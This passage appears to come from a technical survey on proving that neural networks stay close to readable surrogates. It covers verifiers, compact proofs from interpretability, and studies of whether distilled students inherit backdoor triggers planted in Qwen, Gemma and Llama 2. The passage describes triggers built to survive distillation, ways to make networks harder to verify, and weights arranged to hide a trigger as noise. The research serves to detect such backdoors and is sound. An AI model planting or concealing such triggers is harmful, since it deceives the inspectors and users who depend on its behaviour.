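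A linear relaxation can get the same answer without a split. It replaces each uncertain ReLU with a straight line below it and another above it. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is at least α(x − 1), so

$$f(x) - g(x) \;\le\; x - \alpha(x-1) - \frac{x}{2} \;=\; \alpha + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha\right)x .$$

With α = 0 or 1, this gives an upper bound of 1 on the difference. With α = ½, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5. The difference is never negative, because ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2 on this range.

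The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically. In deeper networks even the best lines usually leave some slack, so the verifier combines them with branch and bound. It first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound is too loose, it splits the region, often by the sign of one ReLU's input, and bounds each part again. It stops when it has proved the property on every part or found an input that violates it. The number of parts can double with each ReLU it splits, so 50 uncertain ReLUs could produce about 10¹⁵ parts.

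### Tracking the difference directly

A verifier that bounds f and g separately ignores whatever they have in common. *ReluDiff* (2020) suggests testing this by comparing a network with an identical copy. In our example, separate intervals place f between −1 and 2, so they allow f and its copy to differ by as much as 3. Differential verification instead bounds the difference at every neuron, and would find a difference of zero.

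Suppose matching layers receive the values u in f and v in g, and have weights W_f and W_g. The difference after multiplying by the weights is

$$W_f u - W_g v \;=\; W_f (u - v) + (W_f - W_g)\, v ,$$

which is small if the incoming values and the weights are both close. The ReLUs come next. *Revisiting Differential Verification* works through the four combinations of signs. If both inputs are negative, the difference becomes zero, and if both are positive, it stays the same. If the signs differ, it ends up somewhere between zero and its previous value. A ReLU therefore never enlarges a difference. For example, let f contain ReLU(1.9x) and let g round the weight to 2, with x between −10 and 10. Separate intervals allow a difference of 20, while the direct calculation gives the true limit of 1.

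When the bound is still too loose, *ReluDiff* splits the range of one input, chosen by comparing the two networks' gradients. *NeuroDiff* (2020) uses finer approximations of the same differences. Both methods need two networks with similar structures, such as a network and a copy with rounded weights. A decision tree or a much smaller student has no matching neurons to subtract. In that case, the inspectors can join f and g into one larger network that outputs f(x) − g(x), as we did in the first example, and give it to an ordinary verifier.

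Either way, the verifier has to analyse f. If it can do that, the inspectors could use it to check f's safety directly, and would often get a tighter bound. In the first example, g never exceeds 1 and the difference never exceeds 0.5, so using g shows only that f is at most 1.5. Treating each piece of f as linear shows that f is at most 1. Using g is worthwhile when f and g are so similar that bounding their difference is much easier than bounding f, or when the inspectors want to check many properties on g and need to bound the difference only once.

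### Maximum deviation from a trusted model

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn the comparison into an optimisation problem. They start from a reference model that people already consider safe, such as a long-used credit score or a tree that domain experts have checked. If f is the model under assessment and g the reference, the task is to find

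$$\max_{x \in C} \; D\big(f(x), g(x)\big),$$

which is the worst-case error on C, with D as the measure of difference. The reference need not have been built to imitate f. C should include even very improbable inputs, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. When the full input space is too large or unrealistic, they use all points within a distance r of some example in a data set. Setting r to zero gives back the data set, and raising it takes in stranger inputs.

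The exact maximum is easy to compute when both models are decision trees. A tree divides the inputs into boxes, one for each leaf, and gives a constant output in each box. The difference is therefore constant wherever a leaf of f overlaps a leaf of g, and the program only has to compare the outputs of each pair of leaves whose overlap contains a point of C. Two trees with 16 leaves each need at most 256 comparisons. The program checks a leaf that one input in 100 million reaches the same way it checks any other, so it would detect a trigger in either tree.

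Additive models are also easy. These add up a separate function of each feature, so the difference between two of them is again a sum with one term per feature:

$$f(x) - g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \big(f_j(x_j) - g_j(x_j)\big).$$

If C allows every combination of feature values, the program can maximise each term separately. For 20 features with ten values each, it checks 200 values instead of 10²⁰ combinations. For forests of many trees, an exact answer can take too long, but the search can stop at any time and still return valid upper and lower limits.

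In the case studies, Wei and colleagues compared trees with additive models and looked at the inputs where the two differed most. In census data on income, those inputs had capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the additive model's curve dips oddly, possibly because of a quirk in the data. On mortgage applications, the additive model strongly favored people who had asked for preapproval, even when their debts were so high that the tree rejected them. An expert might agree with the tree's prediction there. In another group, the tree gave everyone the same 65.2% chance of approval, while the additive model gave lower chances to applicants with low incomes and large loans. An expert might well prefer the additive model's predictions for that group. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate and not as proof of danger.

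Their theory is less encouraging when f is a neural network. Suppose that a program can only query the models and must search for the largest difference. If both models consist of a few smooth pieces, the gap between the largest difference found and the true maximum shrinks at worst roughly like

$$\left(\frac{\pi}{q}\right)^{1/(d+2)},$$

where q is the number of queries, π the number of overlapping pieces and d the number of inputs. Even this is slow. With five inputs, halving the gap takes 128 times as many queries. If one of the models is opaque, the guarantee is no better than for two opaque models, because the opaque one might jump anywhere between queries. A readable surrogate is easier to inspect, but by this result its readability does not make it any easier to bound its distance from f.

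Wei and colleagues leave methods designed for neural networks to future work, along with ways to use explanations fitted to a model afterwards.

### Training a surrogate on its largest error

A surrogate fitted to minimise average squared error has little reason to copy a rare jump, as the pJ² calculation showed. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, minimises the largest error instead:

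$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{x \in C} \; |f(x) - g_\theta(x)| ,$$

where θ stands for the surrogate's parameters. A jump of size J now counts in full, however rarely it occurs.

The program evaluates f at an initial set of points and trains the surrogate to minimize the largest error among them, using a smooth approximation of the maximum so that gradient methods work. It then searches all of C for the point where the error is largest, adds that point to the training set and repeats. When it stops, it keeps the surrogate with the smallest worst-case error. It can also fit a second function that gives a separate error limit for each input, so that a large error in one part of C does not widen the margin everywhere.

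Bemporad uses a similar step to get a one-sided guarantee. The program looks for the lowest score that the surrogate gives to any unacceptable input, then moves the threshold so that only inputs with lower scores pass.

These guarantees hold only if the search finds the largest error. Bemporad proves that a standard search algorithm gets within any chosen tolerance after enough steps if there is a known limit on how steeply f and g can change, but the proof doesn't give the number of steps needed. Suppose the error can change by at most 10 per unit of distance on a square with sides of length 1. A grid that guarantees finding the maximum to within 0.01 then needs about 500,000 points, while the search in the examples is limited to 2,000 evaluations. The reported bounds are probably accurate for the smooth functions in the examples, but a planted trigger that affects a tiny part of C could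 easily fall between the points the search evaluates. The surrogate would then omit the trigger, and the bound would be false. A ReLU verifier could remove this risk for networks small enough to verify.

The problems are also small. One example uses a network with two layers, of 10 and 5 neurons, to approximate a bell-shaped function of two inputs, and took about two minutes on a laptop. Another uses 10 neurons to predict how a pendulum moves over the next tenth of a second from its angle, its speed and the applied torque. The largest errors were 2.8% for the angle and 5.7% for the speed.

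### Hard cases and compounding errors

Verification is hard in general because a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions and at least one must be true. If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check a clause:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - (a + b + c)\big)$$

is 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. A network with one such neuron per clause, and a few more to rule out fractional inputs, can have an output that reaches 1 only if the whole puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody knows an algorithm that is. The construction draws on Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017.

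The problem is hard in general, but some cases can be solved quickly. Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a family of networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some of those first proofs took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties in an annual competition with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Vidal and Ferry report that general-purpose solvers for this type of optimisation have become between 1,000 and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

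Depth causes a different difficulty for surrogates that imitate a network layer by layer, as replacement models do. Suppose each imitated layer adds an error of at most e, and each layer can multiply an incoming difference by at most L. After n layers the difference at the output is at most

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) \;=\; e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1} .$$

With e = 0.001, L = 2 and n = 20, the bound is about 1,049, over a million times the error in one layer. With L = 1.1, it would be 0.057. If layers can double differences, guaranteeing that the output stays within 0.1 of the original would require an error of at most about one ten-millionth in each layer.

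The formula assumes that every error is in the worst direction and that every layer amplifies it as much as possible. Real errors partly cancel, so the true difference is usually far smaller. A verifier that follows the differences through the actual weights can prove a bound closer to the true difference, but only by tracking more detail, which makes the number of cases grow again.

### Regions of text

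Verifiers for image classifiers usually consider every image that differs from a given photograph by a small amount in each pixel. People can agree that such images show the same thing. Text has no equivalent kind of small change, because adding the single token "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every token and preserve it. A language model converts tokens to lists of numbers, which can change by small amounts, but most of the nearby lists don't correspond to any text.

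One attempt to get around this is safeNLP, a set of competition problems described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Its creators took medical queries and questions such as "are you a robot?" and generated variants of each with typing errors, swapped words and rephrasings. They converted each variant to a point with 30 coordinates and drew the smallest box around each group of points. The verifier then has to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

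A counterexample here is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that maps to that point. A proof does not cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, and a prompt with a strange trigger string is likely to fall outside it. The proof also leaves out the much larger language model that turns sentences into points. For the inspectors' text model, C would have to be something like every prompt up to a given length, and a union of small boxes around known prompts would not cover it.

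### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and a year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won in 2026 with these results among others:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each proof | Result |
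|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values of one image | 18 of 18 proved |
| Aircraft-taxiing controller, compared with linear surrogates | 203,000 | Ranges of four numbers | 59 proved, 1 refuted |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel of one image | 123 of 200 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes of limited size to one image | 0 proved, 36 of 45 refuted |
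| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set limits, two to six numbers | 6 proved, 6 refuted |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's largest network was fully solved, but two- and three-layer transformers about 2,000 times smaller were not. Like language models, these transformers use attention, whose multiplications and softmax functions are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLUs. One other tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. However, the organisers had already removed images with known counterexamples from that test, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose false proofs.

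The taxiing controller comes closest to what the inspectors need. Its creators had approximated it with a set of linear models, each for its own region, and wanted to know whether the network always stays within a stated margin of them. The property has the form

$$Ax + b + \ell \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + u$$

for every x in the region, where Ax + b is the surrogate and ℓ and u are the margins. This is the second premise of the transfer argument, with separate limits above and below. Several tools settled all 60 cases, so software can prove closeness to a readable surrogate for a network of 203,000 parameters. But the network has only four inputs, and 60 regions with four inputs are a long way from every prompt of 1,000 tokens.

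Another set of problems, about the stability of a small flying drone, omits that premise. Its creators replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12, but these results apply only to the approximation.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was right on 57.2%, with proofs for 35.5%. In theory, one can approximate a function with a network that plain intervals can bound well, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* points out that the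 known construction is probably exponential in size. It is easy to make a network harder to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a program that does this while keeping the network's outputs exactly the same, and a supplier with something to hide could do it too.

When a verifier finishes, it can find counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. One set of 60 problems contains planted counterexamples designed to be hard to find by following gradients. A simple tool that searches by gradients and then tries basic linear bounds found none of them, while α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the test, found 45.

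Verifiers also produce errors. In that same test, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and across the main competition another leading tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 such answers. Many verifiers model networks using exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to the limit can cross it in practice. An AI model wrote most of the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

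## Can understanding a network's mechanism make a proof affordable?

General-purpose verifiers use a network's architecture and weights but no description of the algorithm it has learned, so they often have to split the inputs into a huge number of cases. Someone who knows the algorithm may be able to treat millions of inputs as one case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on very small networks similar to language models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

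Their method has two parts. A program reads the weights and computes a number b, and a proof written by hand establishes that, for any network with the same architecture, b is never higher than the true average performance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(x, f(x))\big] \;\ge\; b .$$

Here s scores the network's output on input x. In the experiments, s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 𝒟 is uniform over inputs, so b is a lower bound on accuracy. Because the handwritten proof covers every network of that architecture, a mistaken account of the mechanism can make b too low to be useful but can't push it above the true accuracy.

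The program could run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but is very slow, or it could return zero, which is always a valid lower bound and takes almost no time. Gross and colleagues get something in between by using their account of the mechanism to simplify the calculation and setting every part that the account does not explain to its most damaging value. They call this second step *pessimal ablation*. It is a much harsher version of a common interpretability test, in which researchers remove whatever an account leaves out and check whether the network still works.

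### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random initialization, to pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to test exhaustively, and the models are right on 99.92% of them on average.

Apart from small terms that depend on position, the score that the network gives to a possible answer z is

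$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} a_i\, V(t_i, z) + D(t_4, z).$$

The four numbers are t₁ to t₄, and aᵢ is the share of attention on tᵢ. V(tᵢ, z) is the amount that attending to tᵢ adds to the score of z, and D is the last number's effect through a direct path that skips the attention head.

The networks attend to large numbers and copy them. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number gets slightly more than half of the attention even when the input also contains three copies of the number one below it. For any number above about 6, V adds more to that number's own score than to any other. Copying can fail for smaller numbers, but the largest number is below 7 in only about one input in 7,000. The direct path contributes little.

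### Checking fewer cases

A weighted average is most extreme when all the weight is on the most extreme value. Gross and colleagues use this fact to prove that if the network answers correctly on certain simple sequences, it also answers correctly on more varied ones. To certify the sequence 50, 31, 8, 20, for example, it is enough to check sequences made only of 50, 31 and 20, and sequences made only of 50, 8 and 20.

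In one group of sequences, the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and 50 fills exactly one of the first three places. Each of the other two places can hold any of the 50 smaller numbers, so the group contains 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences. The program makes only 50 checks, one for each smaller number, using the least favourable order each time. If 45 numbers pass, it counts the network as right on 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences and wrong on the other 1,425, although the network may well get those right too.

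Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of checks grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Their sub-cubic proofs reduce the number of checks by grouping all the numbers that are at least a chosen distance below the largest, instead of checking each one separately. They then combine the worst attention score in the group with the worst copying error, even if these belong to different numbers.

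Adding the minimums of separate parts can give a bound that is far too pessimistic. Suppose one part of the network adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k depends on the largest number and lies between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but the two minimums add up to −10. If the first part varies mostly with the largest number, the program can move the first part's average for each largest number into the second part before taking the minimum. It then needs a separate bound only for the small remainder of the first part.

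| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2.1 million) |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the simplification error | 0.0003% | 2²² |

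The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Cutting the operations by another factor of 16 lowers it by another 25 points. The last bound is vacuous, since it guarantees the right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The simplifications in the last two rows save little computation on a network this small, but they make the computation needed to check the simplified parts grow more slowly as the network gets larger.

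The proof saves much more computation on longer lists. For the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes, compared with 94.1% for lists of five numbers and 91.4% for lists of ten. A general method that tracked every case would have been infeasible, so understanding the mechanism did make a proof practical for this task, once people had done the work of finding the mechanism and designing the proof.

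### Why small errors ruin the bound

The attention scores form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the network might attend to. Every row is nearly the same rising sequence, so a single row and 64 multipliers reproduce the table almost perfectly. The last two rows of the results above use this simplification.

A proof also needs a limit on what the simplification leaves out. The network computes the table by multiplying four matrices, and the shorter proofs are meant to avoid the heavy computation of multiplying them in full. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix in one network and found that the entries in any row of the leftover product differed by less than 1.85. A standard limit based on the most that the leftover product can stretch a vector gives 10.7 for this difference. Applying that limit to each of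 the four matrices and multiplying the results gives about 43.

On this scale, attention rises by about 7 when a number rises by one. An error of 1.85 is about a quarter of a step, too small to make the network attend more to 49 than to 50. An error limit of 43 would not rule out the network attending more to 44 than to 50. The product of the four limits is so large because it covers the case where the direction the first matrix stretches most is also the one the second stretches most, and so on. In the real network these directions don't line up, but proving that without multiplying the matrices would require explaining why, and there may be no short explanation.

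Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless. Many small errors can also add up to far more in the worst case than they typically do. If 10,000 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.001, with signs that behave like coin flips, their total is typically about 0.1, but at worst it is 10. This gap widens as a network gets deeper, as it does for the layer-by-layer bounds on replacement models.

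Overall, the proofs that used more of the mechanism had looser bounds, because the researchers used their knowledge of it to save work and every shortcut lost some detail. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely. This supports the researchers' suggestion that a bound can measure how good an explanation is, but the relationship was noisy. For one kind of proof, how closely the attention table fitted the simple pattern explained only about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

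### A proof about an average

All of these proofs are about averages. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, which allows errors on about 787,000 sequences. If someone had trained one of these networks to give a dangerous answer to a single sequence, say 7, 41, 7, 12, its true accuracy would fall by 0.000006 percentage points, and the same 95.3% guarantee could still hold. The proof removes sampling error from the accuracy figure, but like a measured disagreement rate, it cannot rule out a rare trigger.

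The calculation provides more than a percentage, because the program arrives at 95.3% by counting groups of sequences on which the network is guaranteed to be right. None of those groups can contain a trigger, however rare. An operator could make the union of those groups the certification set and refuse everything else, which would mean refusing about one in 21 uniformly drawn sequences.

Gross and colleagues note that bounds on separate groups of inputs also give a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs. If one group has a guaranteed accuracy of 100% and another has 0%, and 30% of users' inputs come from the second, the overall guarantee is 70%. An attacker who sends only inputs from the second group reduces the guarantee to zero. Choosing a very broad 𝒟 doesn't solve this, because it gives each attack very little weight.

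### Bounding catastrophes instead of mistakes

The template accepts any score that a program can compute, and Gross and colleagues expect that most of their proofs would adapt easily to upper bounds. Let h(x) be 1 if f(x) is in U, the set of unacceptable outputs, and 0 otherwise. Divide the possible inputs into groups R₁, R₂ and so on. If the program can prove that no input in a group leads to an unacceptable output, that group adds nothing to the bound. Otherwise the whole group counts as catastrophic:

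$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x) \in U] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x)] \;\le\; B, \qquad B = \sum_{j \text{ unproved}} \mathcal{D}(R_j).$$

To rule out the trigger in the running example, B would have to be below 10⁻⁸, the frequency of the trigger's cue. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of its inputs unproved, about 4.7 million times that limit.

A strict guarantee requires an even smaller B. If there are N equally likely inputs, the true probability of catastrophe is a multiple of 1/N, so any bound below 1/N proves that the probability is zero. For the largest-of-four task, 1/N is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For ten-token prompts with a vocabulary of 100,000, it is 10⁻⁵⁰. A bound below 1/N turns the average claim into a claim about every input, because leaving even one input unproved would raise the bound to at least 1/N.

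Catastrophes may still be easier to rule out than ordinary mistakes. Many of the sequences that the shorter proofs fail to cover are probably near-ties, where a small unexplained error could make the network answer 49 instead of 50. Suppose only an answer at least ten below the true maximum counts as catastrophic. A number ten below the largest gets about 230,000 times less attention than the largest does, so an unexplained error would have to be far larger to cause a catastrophe than an ordinary mistake. Gross and colleagues bounded only accuracy, so it is unknown how much this would help. A text model's unacceptable outputs may also be closer to its ordinary ones, since both a refusal and a leak can begin with "the password is".

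### Later proofs

The first networks had no MLPs, which hold a large share of the weights in an ordinary language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to small networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division, as on a clock face. Earlier researchers had described the features these networks use, but had to treat the MLP as a black box. The paper explains the MLP as a form of numerical integration, in which many ReLUs approximate the area under a curve. With this explanation, the computation needed to bound the error grows only linearly, rather than with the number of input combinations.

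In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two permutations. In their main example, the permutations are the 120 ways to reorder five objects, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof uses the transfer argument from earlier, with an idealised network as the surrogate. They build this network from their account of the mechanism, calculate the margin by which its correct answer outscores every other answer, and bound how far the original network's scores can be from the idealised ones.

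The idealised network takes little computation to check because it is symmetric. Its score for an answer z to the inputs x and y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 input pairs, and the program has to compute that margin only once. The original network is only approximately symmetric, so the program still has to bound how far it differs from the idealised one. The whole proof ran three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained.

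Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either explanation alone, which suggests that both had left out something important. So compact proofs are a demanding test of interpretability research, even when they are too weak to certify anything. But a threefold reduction in work on 14,400 inputs is far from enough to make verifying a language model practical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, rate compact proofs highly as a way to judge explanations. They also say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where features that share dimensions add further noise.

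### Giving up the worst case, or removing the noise

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case treatment of noise with a typical-case one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, goes further, calling provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". It prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, in which researchers assume by default that unexplained parts have no hidden structure and revise the conclusion if someone finds some. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it.

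Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at the centre, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same largest-of-four network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its results are much closer to the true accuracy. Like the other unproven estimates described earlier, they can be too high. Triggers are a particular danger because an attacker could arrange many small weights so that their effects cancel on ordinary inputs and add up when the trigger appears. Until someone noticed the arrangement, it would look like noise, and the default assumption would be wrong on the inputs that contain the trigger, which are the ones inspectors need it to cover.

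The centre's own worked example is more encouraging. It describes a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" whenever anyone tries it. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and the final gate outputs "true" if either half does. This explanation proves that the output is "true" for all 256 input combinations, even if someone looked for it only because 99% of sampled inputs gave "true". An observation about the average case can therefore lead to a conclusion about every input if the mechanism behind it is exact. The known mechanisms in trained networks are approximate, which is why the error terms matter so much.

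Another option is to change the network. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes projects that fine-tune networks to suppress small effects that roughly average out to zero, so that people can prove things about what remains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a paper on this by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross as forthcoming in 2025. The proof would apply only to the retrained network, so the operator would have to deploy that network and check that it still does its job. But if retraining shrank the unexplained parts enough for the program to certify every group of inputs, the proof would rule out every trigger on those inputs, including any undiscovered triggers from the original network.

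## Do distilled models inherit planted triggers?

Nobody can yet write a compact proof for a network as large as f, so the inspectors might distil f into a smaller student and search the student for triggers instead. This only helps if the student has copied the trigger, which it may not have, because a rare trigger has almost no effect on an average training loss. Several groups have planted triggers in teachers and tested the students, and the results depend heavily on what the students learn from.

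### Answers and probabilities

There are two common ways to distil a language model. In answer-based distillation, the teacher f writes an answer y to each prompt x, and the student g learns to predict that answer token by token. The loss for one answer is

$$-\sum_t \ln g(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where y_{<t} is the part of the answer before token t. In probability-based distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token v:

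$$\sum_t \sum_v f(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\ln \frac{f(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{g(v \mid x, y_{<t})} .$$

This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a company that sells only written answers may withhold.

Probabilities can carry information about a cue that never appears in the distillation prompts. Suppose that planting a trigger in f also raised its chance of refusing ordinary prompts that faintly resemble the cue, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. If 300 of the distillation prompts are like this, there is a 74% chance that f refuses none of them, so its written answers to them would give the student no refusals to copy. But the probabilities show the hundredfold increase on all 300 prompts, and a student that matches them learns part of the link between the cue and refusing.

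With enough data, the difference would disappear. If the teacher samples its answers from its own probabilities, the answer-based loss equals, on average, the probability-based loss plus a constant that does not depend on the student. Written answers therefore contain the same information, but a few thousand of them are a very noisy sample of it.

### Refusal triggers in Qwen and Gemma

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two methods using triggers that make a model refuse harmless requests. They planted four triggers in two open language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, by training them on about 1,000 instructions, half of which paired the trigger with a fixed refusal sentence. They then distilled each teacher into two clean students, one of the same size and one smaller. The 3,000 distillation prompts were either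 general questions or requests to continue a list of numbers, so the two methods and two kinds of prompt gave four channels. None of the students' training examples contained a trigger.

The trigger that transferred best followed a design meant to survive distillation. With it, the teachers refused 99% and 100% of triggered prompts. Students trained on answers refused about 1%, hardly more than before distillation. Students trained on probabilities from the general questions refused 57.5% on average, ranging from 19% for the smaller Qwen student to 85.5% for the larger Gemma student. With the other three triggers, a made-up word and two arbitrary numbers, students trained on probabilities from the same questions averaged about 22%. The table gives the share of triggered prompts refused, averaged over the four students.

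| Trigger | Before distillation | Answers, number lists | Answers, questions | Probabilities, number lists | Probabilities, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to survive | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| "BadMagic" | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| "86465" | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 15.3% | 22.0% |
| "19152" | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 23.1% |

Teachers and students refused clean prompts at similarly low rates. With the trigger that transferred best, the teachers refused 5.5% and 2.5%, students trained on probabilities from the questions refused 4% to 6%, and students trained on answers to the questions refused at most 1.5%. Mansurov and colleagues do not report how often a student and its teacher agree on clean prompts, so their results cannot be compared with a fidelity score such as the 99.99% in the running example.

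The inherited refusals were also worded differently from the teacher's. None of the students ever produced the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, so a search for that sentence would have found nothing, even in the student that refused 85.5% of the time. An AI judge had to classify the responses instead. Some students gave the cue as their reason for refusing. One declined to write a database query, saying that "BadMagic" was not a valid keyword, which looks like a sensible check on the input.

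Answer-based distillation did pass on other properties. In one test, a teacher was trained on school science questions, and the smaller Qwen student then learned from its answers on other subjects. The student's score on a separate test of school science questions rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. With a clean teacher, it fell to 49.2%. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that training on a subject shifts a model's answers to many prompts, whereas a trigger leaves most answers unchanged. This explanation is plausible, but most of their results come from a single training run, and they report no clean-teacher comparison for the triggers.

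### Ordinary triggers and triggers built to survive

Probability-based distillation does not always pass on a trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six versions of the language model Llama 2, each with an existing kind of trigger meant to make it comply with harmful requests. One trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024", from the sleeper-agents experiment. They distilled each model into a clean copy of Llama 2 using the teacher's probabilities on a popular set of instructions. The students complied with at most 5.7% of triggered harmful requests, and adding the trigger raised no student's compliance rate by more than three percentage points.

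Five of the six teachers were weak examples of a planted trigger, since they complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests. The sixth complied with 93.3%, but its student complied with only 2.0%. That student and its teacher scored within 0.01 of each other on three standard benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. An inspector relying on these scores would have judged the student an excellent copy, even though it had lost the teacher's most dangerous behaviour.

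De Muri and colleagues attribute these failures to the cues being rare in ordinary instructions. They also show that an attacker who expects distillation can build triggers that survive it. In their main tests, students complied with up to about 60% of triggered harmful requests. Another set of triggers switched the model's replies to French, and one passed from Llama 2 to a student from a different developer, Mistral. That student replied in French to 68.6% of triggered prompts and 3.3% of clean ones.

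Benchmark scores did not distinguish students that kept a trigger from students that lost it. A Llama 2 student that inherited part of a surviving trigger complied with 25.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 5.1% when it was absent. It also scored within 0.01 of its teacher on all three benchmarks. These scores measure accuracy, not how often student and teacher agree on individual inputs.

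The two studies give different results for ordinary triggers, even for the same cue. "BadMagic" produced refusals on 21.5% of triggered prompts in Mansurov and colleagues' students, but harmful answers on only 0.7% in De Muri and colleagues' student. The trigger was much weaker in De Muri and colleagues' teacher, where it worked 23.3% of the time compared with nearly 100% in the other study. But the teacher whose trigger worked 93.3% of the time did not pass it on either, so a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation. Chat models already refuse some requests, so a student may learn to refuse more often more easily than it learns to comply with requests its safety training opposes. Neither study tests this, and an inspector can't assume that a result for one behaviour holds for another.

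### When the training prompts contain the cue

Training a student on its teacher's answers passes on a planted trigger quite well if the trigger appears in the training prompts. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, put a trigger for harmful answers in 2% of the distillation prompts. Students trained on the teacher's answers gave harmful responses to 56.7% of triggered test prompts, and the rate was 61.7% for students trained on the teacher's probabilities. It rose to 89.2% with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token.

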